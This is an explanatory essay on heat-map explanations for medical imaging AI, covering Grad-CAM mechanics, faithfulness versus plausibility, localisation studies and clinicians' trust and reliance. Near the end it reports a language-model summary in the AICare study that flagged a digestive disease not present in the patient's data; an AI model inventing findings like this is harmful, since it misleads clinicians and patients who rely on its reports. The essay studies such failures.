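# Medical AI explanations that highlight the wrong region, and what they do to clinicians' trust

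## Heat maps, mismatched explanations and trust

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician advice about a particular patient, such as a suggested diagnosis. In medical imaging, the software is usually a neural network, a program that learns from many labelled images. The reasons for its output can't be read directly from its internal numbers, so developers often attach an explanation to the advice. This is usually a heat map, or saliency map, which is a coloured overlay marking the areas of the image estimated to have influenced the output. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes how a doctor can use such an explanation to check whether the tool is focusing on relevant parts of an image or irrelevant ones. Heat maps sometimes highlight irrelevant parts, and it is not obvious what doctors should conclude from that,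 or what they do conclude.

### One X-ray and four heat maps

For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built an AI system that suggests findings on chest X-rays and ran an experiment with 85 doctors and medical students. For each case, participants saw an X-ray, some context about the patient, one suggested finding such as "Pneumonia" and, in some conditions, a heat map. They then rated the finding as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, the most used method in clinician studies, which produces them from a neural network's internal signals. Red normally marks the areas with the most influence, and yellow and light blue those with less.

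Suppose the X-ray shows a patient who has a cough, a fever and, in fact, pneumonia. Pneumonia appears on an X-ray as an opacity, a whitish patch where fluid and inflamed tissue have taken the place of air. Here the opacity lies low in the left lung, most of it in plain view and the rest behind the heart. The image contains other things too: a metal letter near the shoulder that marks the side of the body, a wire from a heart monitor, the faint round shadow of a nipple over the right lung, and a little fluid at the base of the left one. The system's advice is "pneumonia", which is right. Its heat map could look like any of these:

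- The colour sits on the visible opacity. A doctor who has already spotted the patch finds nothing odd.
- The colour sits on the metal letter and the shoulder beside it. This is an irrelevant region, a highlighted area with no medical bearing on the suggested diagnosis.
- One large red blob covers the opacity, the edge of the heart and the wire. This is a mixed region: it contains both relevant and irrelevant features, so the map does not show which of them mattered.
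- The colour sits on the fluid and leaves the opacity bare. The fluid has some bearing on the diagnosis, since it can accompany pneumonia, but the map misses the main evidence.

A mismatched explanation is one that points to something other than what the clinician expects to support the diagnosis. The maps on the shoulder and on the fluid both qualify. The mixed region is harder to classify, because one doctor will see the opacity inside it and feel reassured while another will see the wire and start to worry, and the map doesn't show which of them is right. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a kidney-shaped area, where we do not know whether the machine has picked up the kidney or something else in the same place. The same doubt applies to the tidy map on the opacity, though it is easier to forget there.

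Clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps from *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories. The network had classified every image correctly, but in 9 maps the colour visibly followed an artefact, meaning something in the image that is not a sign of disease. In 95, the colour matched the expected region completely or partly. These figures add up to more than 100, so at least four maps did both, which is roughly what a mixed region means. Counting complete and partial matches together tends to hide such cases.

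Developers sometimes dismiss heat-map colour outside the relevant anatomy too quickly. *Computer-aided diagnostic for classifying chest X-ray images using deep ensemble learning* shows Grad-CAM maps for two pneumonia X-rays, one of which has some colour outside the lungs. It concludes that marks outside the lungs were not decisive, because only a few images had them. But a mark that appears in only a few images could still have determined how the model classified those images.

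### Faithful, plausible, correct

People who call a heat map "good" may mean different things. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two of them. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Kayser and colleagues add explanation correctness, which is how much of what an explanation says or marks is medically right, whatever the model used.

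A heat map can be faithful, plausible or medically correct without being either of the others. Suppose the network predicted "pneumonia" from the metal letter because letters of that style came from a hospital with many pneumonia patients. A shortcut like this predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *What are radiological deep learning models actually learning?* describes a pneumonia network that learned to identify the hospital system an X-ray came from. If the network relied on the metal letter, a map that highlights the letter is faithful, but it convinces nobody and marks nothing of medical interest. A map that highlights the nipple shadow is unfaithful and medically wrong, but it may convince a hurried junior doctor who mistakes the shadow for an opacity. A map that highlights a small patch on the part of the opacity behind the heart is medically correct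 but unfaithful, and a doctor who cannot make out anything there will find it implausible.

The most troubling map for this network would be one that colours the visible opacity. It would look plausible and mark the correct region, but conceal the metal letter's influence. The doctor would have no reason to suspect that the network may give a wrong answer for the next patient, from another hospital. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, at least where someone takes it for the model's real reasoning.

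Doctors cannot guard against this by examining the heat map more closely. They can say whether an explanation seems plausible to them, and experts can judge whether it is correct, as three radiologists did for Kayser and colleagues on a scale from 1 to 7. But Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge whether an explanation is faithful to it would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test the model instead. They can erase the highlighted area and see whether the model's output changes, or scramble the model's learned parameters and see whether the heat map changes. A method explains nothing about the model if its output stays the same after the scrambling, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*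 (2026) still describes validating faithfulness as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or type of input, rather than whether it is faithful in general.

An unfaithful heat map could still be useful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine software that answers questions about text, with a heat map that highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The map is unfaithful by design, yet users do better with it because they learn to distrust answers with silly-looking explanations. A similar map for X-rays would colour the opacity whenever the advice is right and the shoulder whenever it is wrong. An experiment in which heat maps help doctors therefore does not show that the maps are faithful.

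The thought experiment works only because better maps accompany better advice, which real systems do not guarantee. Among the cases in Kayser and colleagues' experiment, the system correctly identified aspiration (material breathed into the lungs) but gave explanations that the radiologists rated poorly. It also wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, with explanations that they rated highly.

### Trust and reliance

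Studies of clinicians often use Madsen and Gregor's (2000) model of trust. *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022) reports the definition of human-computer trust as the extent to which a user is confident in an artificially intelligent decision aid and willing to act on its recommendations. Three of its five components concern what the user thinks of the system: perceived understandability (the user can predict how it will behave), perceived technical competence (it does the task accurately with the information it gets) and perceived reliability (it works consistently). The other two are closer to feeling. Faith is belief in advice that the user cannot check, and personal attachment is liking the system enough to miss it if it were gone.

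Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire has five items for each of its five components, and researchers often average all 25 into one score, according to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*. The items correlate well with one another. But *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) points out that the items about competence and understandability may measure the user's mental picture of the system as much as trust in it. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust* reports that the emotional components are the strongest indicators of trust, and that no full validation of the scale had appeared.

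A heat map that highlights the metal letter ought to lower agreement with the technical competence item "The system uses appropriate methods to reach decisions". Understandability might rise at the same time, since the doctor now has an idea of what the system does, and personal attachment probably would not change. The average over 25 items could then stay flat even though the doctor's opinion of the system had changed in a way that matters.

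A questionnaire also cannot show what the doctor does next. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, and hold that trust guides reliance without fully determining it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. Madsen and Gregor's definition partly blurs this distinction, because willingness to act is already an intention, though not the act itself. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, and argue that trust ratings do not reveal whether people rely on AI appropriately. Twenty of those experiments used novices, so their results may not apply to doctors.

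Reliance, then, is whether the clinician follows the advice, and whether that was a good idea depends on the advice:

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

The table doesn't show what the clinician thought before seeing the advice. A doctor who had already decided on pneumonia and then reads "pneumonia" agrees with the advice but wasn't swayed by it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) counts over-reliance more strictly, only when a person was right at first, received wrong advice and switched. Measuring this requires recording a first answer before showing the advice.

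Calibrated trust is high when the advice is likely to be right and low when it is likely to be wrong. Matching the overall level of trust to the system's overall accuracy is not enough. Suppose a system gives yes-or-no advice about pneumonia on 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. A doctor who follows all of it is right 70 times and over-relies 30 times. A more sceptical doctor follows 70 pieces of advice chosen at random, which matches the system's accuracy. This doctor accepts 49 of the 70 right ones and rejects 9 of the 30 wrong ones, and so is right only 58 times. To do better than the first doctor, the sceptic would need to tell good advice from bad for each patient. Lee and See use "calibration" for the match between trust and capability, and "resolution" for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

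A heat map might help here, but it cannot make the advice more accurate. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes perceived from actual trustworthiness, and a heat map can change at most the perceived kind. If a map highlighting the shoulder makes doctors doubt the advice, that doubt prevents over-reliance when the advice is wrong but causes under-reliance when it is right, as it is for the patient above.

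### Three views of a mismatch

Heat maps dominate research on how clinicians respond to AI explanations of images. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated such explanations. Of these, 37 used attribution methods, which score parts of the input by importance and typically display the scores as a heat map. Twenty studies used Grad-CAM, one of these methods, and 20 used X-rays, the most common type of image. The studies tend to be small, with a median of 10 clinicians, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. Thirty-three measured trust or confidence with a dedicated instrument, but only six explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice.

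Researchers hold roughly three views on mismatched maps. One is that clinicians trust a system when its explanations match clinical reasoning, so a mismatch lowers trust and developers should eliminate it. Another, which Cinà and colleagues defend, is that explanations are a check on the system, so one that looks wrong is a useful warning and should lower trust in that piece of advice. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) take a third view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They doubt that current explanations can provide this check for individual patients, and think trust should rest on rigorous validation of the system, regardless of how the map for one patient looks.

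Much of the disagreement is over the factual question of whether the colour strays onto regions such as the shoulder more often when the advice is wrong. If it does, doctors can learn something from a mismatch, provided that a busy clinician can spot it in a blurry patch of red. If it doesn't, doctors who react to mismatches will only become more sceptical at random. The views also differ on whether a doctor is supposed to trust the system as a whole or its diagnosis for a particular patient. A system with an excellent record can still be wrong about the patient on the screen, and a map that highlights the metal letter may be a reason to doubt the system even when its diagnosis for that patient is right.

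## How a heat map comes to mark the wrong region

Colour on a shoulder in a heat map can mean that the network used something there, that the mapping method misrepresented what the network used, or that the map is too blurry to locate the evidence. A doctor should react differently to each, but all three can produce the same picture. Tracing how Grad-CAM, one such method, turns the network's internal signals into colours shows why. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues developed it on photographs of everyday objects (*Grad-CAM*, 2016), but the calculation is the same for an X-ray.

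### From internal signals to colour

Selvaraju and colleagues built Grad-CAM for convolutional networks, which process an image in layers. Each layer slides many small filters over the output of the layer before it. A filter responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs, and its responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map. Early filters respond to edges and spots, and later ones to larger, more complex patterns. The grids usually shrink from layer to layer. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained the convolutional network DenseNet-121 on 320-by-320-pixel chest X-rays. Its last convolutional layer produces 1,024 feature maps, each with only 10 by 10 cells. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer because its patterns are the most complex ones that still have a position in the image.

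The calculation starts from the network's score for one diagnosis, say pneumonia. Call the score $y$, and call the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ $A^k_{ij}$. For each of these values, software computes a gradient, which is how fast the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over all $Z$ cells of a feature map gives the map a single weight:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

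A positive weight means that more of this pattern would, on average across the image, push the pneumonia score up. Grad-CAM then multiplies every feature map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and replaces negative totals with zero:

$$L_{ij} = \max\left(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\right)$$

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative totals to show only the evidence for the diagnosis. When they kept the negative totals, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object. The last step stretches the small grid to the size of the image, blending between neighbouring cells, and turns the numbers into colours.

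A grid of 2 by 2 cells is small enough to work through by hand. The patient is again the one with pneumonia low in the left lung. X-rays show the patient as if facing the viewer, so the opacity falls in the bottom right cell. The wire from the heart monitor crosses the same cell, and the metal letter is in the top left. Suppose the network has just three feature maps, whose patterns are easy to name (in real networks they often aren't).

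| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy patches | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Metal | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Clear lung | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | −0.7 | −1.1 | 2.4 | |
| Negatives removed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 2.4 | |

The weight of 0.5 for cloudy patches is the average of four gradients, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The bottom right cell gets 0.5 × 4 from the opacity and 0.2 × 2 from the wire, for a total of 2.4. The top right cell gets 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.7, which Grad-CAM sets to zero.

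On the screen, the bottom right would be red and the letter would have a fainter glow. The doctor would probably conclude that the network found the opacity, which is mostly true, but a sixth of the value in that cell came from the wire. The map doesn't show this because Grad-CAM adds up the contributions within a cell and keeps only the total. The colour would be the same if the wire had contributed 2.0 and the opacity 0.4. Grad-CAM produces a mixed region like this whenever relevant and irrelevant features that raise the score share a cell. The map also leaves out the evidence against pneumonia. The network responded to clear lung in two of the four cells, but the doctor sees no colour there.

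### What one cell covers

Real grids are finer than 2 by 2, but coarser than the smooth colours suggest. Selvaraju and colleagues report grids of 14 by 14 cells for two older networks. Networks that take in images of 224 by 224 pixels and shrink them by a factor of 32 typically have a 7 by 7 grid.

If a chest X-ray shows an area 40 centimetres wide and high, one cell of a 14-by-14 grid is about 2.9 centimetres across and covers about 8 square centimetres. One cell of a 7-by-7 grid is about 5.7 centimetres across and covers about 33. A nodule one centimetre across fills about 10% of the smaller cell's area and 2% of the larger's. An X-ray also superimposes everything between the front and the back of the chest, so if the chest is 20 centimetres deep, the smaller cell covers roughly 160 cubic centimetres of tissue and the larger 650, including ribs, blood vessels and perhaps part of the heart.

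Enlarging the grid to fit the image spreads the colour further. When a single cell has a high value and its neighbours are at zero, the blended colour reaches the centres of the neighbouring cells before it fades out. In a 7-by-7 grid, that makes a blob about 11 centimetres across. For the patient above, such a blob would cover the opacity, the edge of the heart, the wire and the fluid. Blending creates this gradual fade from a single high value, although the fade looks like a gradation from strong to weak influence in the network's output.

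Each value in the final grid also depends on much more of the X-ray than its own square, because each filter combines neighbouring values from the layer before, and these overlaps add up over many layers. A cell over the opacity may get part of its value from something several centimetres away. A finer grid would reduce the blur but wouldn't remove this problem.

### One picture, three causes

Suppose the strongest colour on the patient's map is on the metal letter and the shoulder beside it. The network's advice is still "pneumonia", which is correct.

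One possible cause is the shortcut described earlier, in which the network uses the letter to identify the hospital. The map then accurately shows what the network relied on, and the doctor has good reason to worry about how it will perform on patients from other hospitals.

The network may instead have correctly used the opacity, while the map highlights the letter. Grad-CAM can make this error because it gives each feature map a single weight for the whole image, equal to the map's average gradient. Suppose a feature map responds to compact bright patches, with a value of 5 at the letter, 4 at the opacity and 0 in the other two cells. If later layers don't use this pattern in the top left corner, where the letter is, the gradient might be 2 at the opacity and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM then applies the average gradient of 0.5 to every cell, which gives the letter 2.5 and the opacity 2.0.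 The letter is the hottest spot on the map, although slightly changing the value there would not change the score.

This error doesn't occur in some networks, such as DenseNet-121. That network ends by averaging each feature map over the whole grid and adding up the averages with fixed weights, so each feature map's gradient is the same in every cell and averaging it loses nothing. Chapagai and colleagues show that, before negative values are removed, the cells of the heat map add up to the score, apart from a scaling factor and a constant. For such a network, the heat map is an exact account of the final grid but not of the tissue, because the grid cells overlap in the tissue they cover.

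The remaining cause is the heat map's coarse resolution. If the opacity were near the top of the lung, a few centimetres from the shoulder, a single hot cell could spread colour over both. The picture would then show a red shoulder even though the network had used the right sign and the calculation had introduced no error.

These causes call for different reactions. A shortcut is a reason to distrust the system, possibly for all patients. A misreport is a reason to ignore the map and judge the advice in some other way. With a coarse map, it makes sense to examine the tissue around the colour before concluding anything. In *Guidelines and Evaluation of Clinical Explainable AI in Medical Image Analysis*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2022) warn that clinicians who confuse these causes may reject a correct suggestion merely because the explanation method performed poorly. They also warn that developers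 who choose a method because its maps look reasonable may end up with one that makes wrong advice look well founded.

Skill at reading X-rays doesn't solve this, because the picture no longer contains the information. Someone with access to the network could erase the letter and run the X-ray again. A collapse in the pneumonia score would suggest that the network had used the letter as a shortcut, while a steady score would suggest that the letter didn't matter and that the map is misleading or blurred. This test is imperfect because a blanked-out patch can itself change the score if the network wasn't trained on images with such patches. A developer could also check whether the colour keeps returning to the letter in maps from hundreds of patients. A doctor with only one patient's map can't even tell whether a mixed region reflects a mismatch that needs explaining, which is partly why some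 researchers oppose using heat maps to justify advice about individual patients.

### Randomising the network

Some methods produce heat maps that may not depend on the network at all, though the examples so far have assumed that they do. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests that have become a standard starting point for checking this.

In the scrambling test mentioned earlier, Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, starting at the output end and working back layer by layer until nothing learned remained, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network on the result. This network memorised the shuffled labels for more than 95% of its training images, but it could only guess on new ones. If a method draws similar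 maps for this network and a properly trained one, the maps don't explain any relationship between images and labels, such as the one between CT scans and diagnoses in Adebayo and colleagues' medical example.

They ran the tests on a large network for photographs and on smaller ones for pictures of digits and clothing. Grad-CAM and plain gradient maps passed. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative signals on their way back through the network and gives crisp, detailed maps, failed the parameter test. Its maps stayed the same however much of the network was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the two methods together, also failed. Two other methods gave mixed results. After they scrambled several blocks of layers, a viewer could still make out the shape of a bird in these methods' maps, but the pattern of positive and negative values was unrelated to the original.

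This seems to happen because these methods partly trace outlines. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp boundaries without using a trained network, and the two looked strikingly alike. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would mark the ribs, the border of the heart and the metal letter, whatever disease was present. A doctor could easily mistake some of these lines for evidence.

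Later studies complicated these findings but did little to restore confidence in the maps. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) applied the parameter test to radiology. Of eight methods, five failed on a set of X-rays with pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and two failed on a set with pneumonia. All eight failed at least one of the study's four criteria, which also covered localisation and whether the maps stay stable when researchers repeat the training or change the network. The difference between the two sets suggests that the result depends on the task as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued this directly. It used images that contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so that the relevant region was known in advance. Guided Backpropagation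 also passed on these tasks.

Passing this test is only weak evidence that a map marks the right region. When Chapagai and colleagues gave the final layer of DenseNet-121 random values, the new Grad-CAM maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same ranking of pixels), so the maps do depend on what the network learned. But the misleading map of the metal letter above would also pass, because its weight comes from the network's gradients, which would change if the network were scrambled. The test can detect a method that ignores the network, but not one that uses the network's signals and still highlights the wrong place.

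### Comparing maps with radiologists' outlines

Another approach measures how often the colour falls on the disease. Many of these comparisons use CheXlocalize, a public set of chest X-rays from Stanford on which two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists marked the same findings to show how closely people agree. The hit rate is the share of cases in which the hottest point of a map falls inside the reference outline. Overlap, a stricter measure, is the area shared by the map and the outline divided by the total area they cover together.

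All seven mapping methods tested on CheXlocalize did worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM was generally the best of them, but its hit rate was on average about 29% below the radiologists', and 66% below for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small or had complicated shapes, as one would expect from a coarse grid, and it often merged separate patches of disease into one large area. On the overlap measure, it did beat the radiologists for two findings, atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material).

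These results date from 2022, and newer networks have not closed the gap. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, Chapagai and colleagues report a hit rate of 57.5% for Grad-CAM with DenseNet-121, against 88.8% for radiologists. They also trained a vision transformer, a newer type of network that splits the image into square patches and combines information from all of them at every stage. Its Grad-CAM maps hit only 38.1% of the findings. Transformers may be using worse evidence, or Grad-CAM may suit them poorly because it was designed for convolutional networks. Chapagai and colleagues lean towards the second explanation and rely on other methods for their transformer.

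The accuracy of heat maps varies widely between diseases and hospitals. At the hospital that supplied the training data, DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts, which are big and always in the same place. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, they hit 5.3% of cases of thickened pleura, the lining around the lungs. Across all findings, the hit rate was 48.7% at the training hospital, 54.1% at Stanford and 32.7% in Hanoi. So a doctor who has learned to expect sensible maps for one disease or at one hospital can't assume the same for another.

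Developers who evaluate their own systems often report much better figures. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* gives Grad-CAM a hit rate of 91% and an overlap of 0.72 on 912 CT images. *HybridCATNet* reports an overlap of 0.81 on pneumonia X-rays. Clinicians gave the maps from *PulmoX-Net* a mean plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, though they saw only cases that the network had classified correctly. CT heat maps may be easier to get right, because each image shows a thin slice and organs don't lie on top of one another. The 0.81 for X-rays is harder to believe. When radiologists independently outlined the CheXlocalize findings, their average overlap with each other was never above 0.72 for any finding, even the enlarged heart. The images and the disease differ, so this doesn't refute the result, but the gap is a reason to ask how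 the reference marks were made.

A more basic problem with all of these hit rates is that they cannot show whether a miss comes from the network, the mapping method or the grid, and the doctor cannot tell either. A hit also doesn't prove that the map shows what the network relied on. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a thought experiment. In an imaginary set of X-rays, every image with a fracture carries the letter R and every image without one carries the letter L, and a network learns to go by the letter alone. One explanation method highlights the letter, and another highlights random pieces of bone. The random method will sometimes hit a fracture by chance, so it gets a higher hit rate than the accurate method, which never does.

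Some mismatches between a heat map and a radiologist's markings aren't really mistakes. Wienholt and colleagues point out that a radiologist asked to mark an enlarged heart will outline the whole heart, while a map often highlights just the edges that distinguish a large heart from a normal one. Both are reasonable, but they overlap little. The poor localisation figures show that mismatches are common, but they don't measure how many reflect bad reasoning by the network.

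### One X-ray, several maps

Grad-CAM is one of many methods, and the developer's choice among them can change which region a heat map highlights. Wienholt and colleagues applied three methods to the same network and the same X-rays. For enlarged hearts, the hottest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in 37.6% of cases with Grad-CAM, 24.6% with Grad-CAM++ (a variant that weights the feature maps differently) and 21.7% with Eigen-CAM. Many patients would therefore have had a reassuring map from one method and a mismatched one from another, even though the network's advice was the same. Eigen-CAM is also poorly suited to explaining a diagnosis, because it produces the same map whichever diagnosis one asks about.

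Chapagai and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with two methods that work differently. LIME divides the X-ray into irregular pieces, blanks out random combinations of them (1,000 in this study) and fits a simple formula to how the score changes. SHAP estimates how much each part of the image adds to the score compared with a set of other X-rays (here, 50). LIME and SHAP need a lot of computing, so the researchers ran them only on random samples of up to 500 X-rays per site. For the findings a network flagged on these X-rays, they measured how concentrated each method's colour was on the chest rather than the shoulders, arms and background. They also checked whether the methods ranked the cases in the same order.

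With DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.66 and 0.79 depending on the hospital, while LIME agreed much less with either (0.06 to 0.45). With the vision transformer, LIME and SHAP agreed moderately (0.51 to 0.62) and Grad-CAM agreed little with either (0.08 to 0.22). An X-ray with unusually stray colour under one method may therefore look ordinary under another. These correlations compare one summary number per map, so they don't measure how far the colours overlapped in each image.

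Some of the disagreement between methods is legitimate, because they measure different things. One method measures how the score changes when an area of the image goes blank, while another measures which cells of the last layer contributed to the score. Both results can be accurate. A doctor looking at a red patch on the screen usually won't know which of these it shows, and would need to know that to interpret a mismatch.

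Better methods may help, but it is hard to say which methods are better. Wienholt and colleagues built a network that avoids some of Grad-CAM's problems. It cuts an X-ray into 64 square patches, scores each one independently, and averages the scores. The map displays these patch scores, so it can't leave out a region that influenced the result. Its average hit rate on CheXlocalize was 48.5%, against 37.6% for Grad-CAM on a conventional network and 81.4% for radiologists. But when they measured overlap on cases where the disease was present and the map had marked an area, Grad-CAM reached 0.23 and the patch map only 0.16. Even exact patch scores don't show what inside a patch mattered, so if an opacity and a wire are in the same patch, the map can't show which one influenced the result.

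When several methods mark the same region, the network is more likely to have used that region, but its advice is no more likely to be right. On one X-ray in Wienholt and colleagues' study, the network wrongly diagnosed pneumothorax, and all four methods highlighted the chest tube, a drain that doctors insert to treat that condition. The methods agreed because the network had used the tube as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

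### Does the colour stray more when the advice is wrong?

Even an unfaithful heat map would be useful if it looked wrong mainly when the AI's advice was wrong, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment. Jin and colleagues call this property informative plausibility. They tested 16 common heat-map methods on two tasks in which the network combines several types of scan of the same patient. No method met their standard for informative plausibility or for faithfulness.

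Chapagai and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. Their two networks each made 303,768 decisions about whether a finding was present, using X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the positive decisions were wrong, depending on the network and the site. Some of the apparent errors at the training hospital were probably correct decisions, because its labels came from automatic processing of written reports. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen correct positive decision would have its heat map colour more concentrated on the chest than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. For DenseNet-121's Grad-CAM maps, the figure was 48% at the training hospital, 49% at Stanford and 62% in Hanoi. For the transformer, it stayed between 52% and 54%.

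The network's own confidence did better, at 61% to 69%. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's positive decisions were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, choosing by the maps was slightly worse than keeping every decision. The researchers also fitted a warning system there that combined confidence with the maps. In Hanoi, the maps made this system less accurate because the relationship between stray colour and error had reversed.

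The heat maps for right and wrong decisions were about equally concentrated on the chest, and colour was denser outside the chest than inside it in fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive decisions. Most false positives probably come from a feature in the chest that resembles pneumonia, perhaps a nipple shadow or two crossing ribs, rather than from the shoulder. The colour then falls on that feature.

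The study measured only whether the colour was on the chest, so a map marking the wrong lung scored as well as one marking the opacity. It also involved no clinicians. A doctor who recognises the nipple shadow under the red patch has information that this measure leaves out, and could in principle do better.

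## The view that explanations must match clinical reasoning to earn trust

If explanations highlight the wrong region about as often when the advice is right as when it is wrong, a doctor who loses trust at every mismatch will reject a lot of good advice. One response is to make explanations look the way doctors expect. On this view, a mismatch is a defect in the product, and developers must give reasons that clinicians recognise, even if the system is accurate. The idea is also common outside medicine. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, reports that most authors who list the qualities of a good explanation include plausibility.

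### From a red shoulder to rejected advice

In the earlier case of the patient with pneumonia low in the left lung, the doctor expects the heat map to highlight the whitish patch, but it colours the metal letter and the shoulder. The doctor might conclude that the system is incompetent, because it reached the right diagnosis for a reason that would be unacceptable from a medical student. Or the doctor might think there could be a good reason, but be unable to work out what it is or predict what the system will do next. In Madsen and Gregor's terms, the first conclusion lowers perceived technical competence and the second lowers perceived understandability. Either way, the doctor remembers it and gives the system's advice less weight for the next patient, even if that advice is right and its map looks fine.

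Each step in this argument is reasonable. A consultant who heard a junior colleague diagnose pneumonia from the shoulder on a chest X-ray would check that colleague's next few diagnoses more carefully. The doctor also has little other evidence for judging the system. The heat map appears immediately, but the true diagnosis may take days to emerge, and the doctor may never learn how often the system was right.

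Doctors who trust a system only when its explanations match their own reasoning may reject correct advice. Suppose a system is right about 90 of 100 patients, and 40 of its explanation maps look wrong, with no connection between the two. A doctor who ignores the advice whenever the map looks wrong discards about 36 right suggestions to avoid 4 wrong ones. The doctor would reach many of those 36 diagnoses unaided, but would miss the others because of the maps.

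### Clinicians' own judgement as the yardstick

Some of the best evidence that clinicians reason this way comes from CONCERN, a system that hospitals were already using. It predicts whether a patient is about to deteriorate, based on what nurses write and how often they record things such as vital signs, and displays a green, yellow or red circle beside the patient's name. Schwartz and colleagues interviewed eight nurses, eight physicians and a physician assistant who had worked with it for between one and six months at two American hospitals. They judged its accuracy mainly by comparing the colour with their own impression of the patient, and trusted it more when the two agreed and less when they didn't. One nurse said that a green circle on a patient who seemed worrying would hinder trust.

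These disagreements, though, were about predictions rather than explanations. A nurse who is worried about a patient and sees a green circle thinks the system is wrong about the patient, whereas a doctor who sees "pneumonia" with the shoulder highlighted in red may agree with the diagnosis and object only to the apparent reason. Applying the CONCERN findings to heat maps assumes that clinicians treat both kinds of disagreement alike. The interviews come closest to testing this assumption where clinicians discuss the factors behind the predictions, such as how often nurses write notes. A nurse pointed out that nurses write one note per shift whether or not anything has happened, and some clinicians doubted that note frequency could predict deterioration at all.

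Not everyone who disagreed with CONCERN stopped trusting it, either. Some clinicians treated the circle as one piece of information among many and saw little harm in an occasional miss. One nurse still respected the system because its misses were too rare to call it "garbage". So the final step of the chain, in which the doctor discounts later advice, seems to depend on how often the clinician finds the system wrong and how heavily they relied on it to begin with. The interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have made people more polite about the system.

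When they disagreed with the system, a few nurses changed what they wrote in the record, or said they would, so that the colour would match their impression of the patient. If this works, the system will seem more accurate to them but will be no better at spotting what they miss.

Zhu, Sui and colleagues studied clinicians' reactions to explanations directly in *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026). Their system, AICare, uses laboratory results and other records to estimate a dialysis patient's risk of dying within a year, or the risk of premature birth in a pregnancy with twins or more. It lists the factors behind each estimate, shows each factor's importance as a percentage, and adds a summary written by a language model. Sixteen clinicians, 13 in nephrology (kidney medicine) and three in obstetrics, each assessed ten past cases, using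 AICare for five of them. Nine of the clinicians then gave interviews.

Several of them objected to particular weights. A chief physician distrusted the system when it prioritised cystatin C, a marker of kidney function, in a context where that contradicted conventional knowledge. A senior nurse suspected that it overemphasised uric acid. The strongest reaction came when the written summary flagged a digestive disease although the value in the patient's data was zero. "When the conclusion contradicts clinical common sense, the doctor cannot trust it," another chief physician said. Zhu and colleagues conclude that illogical weights and invented findings cause immediate and severe drops in trust.

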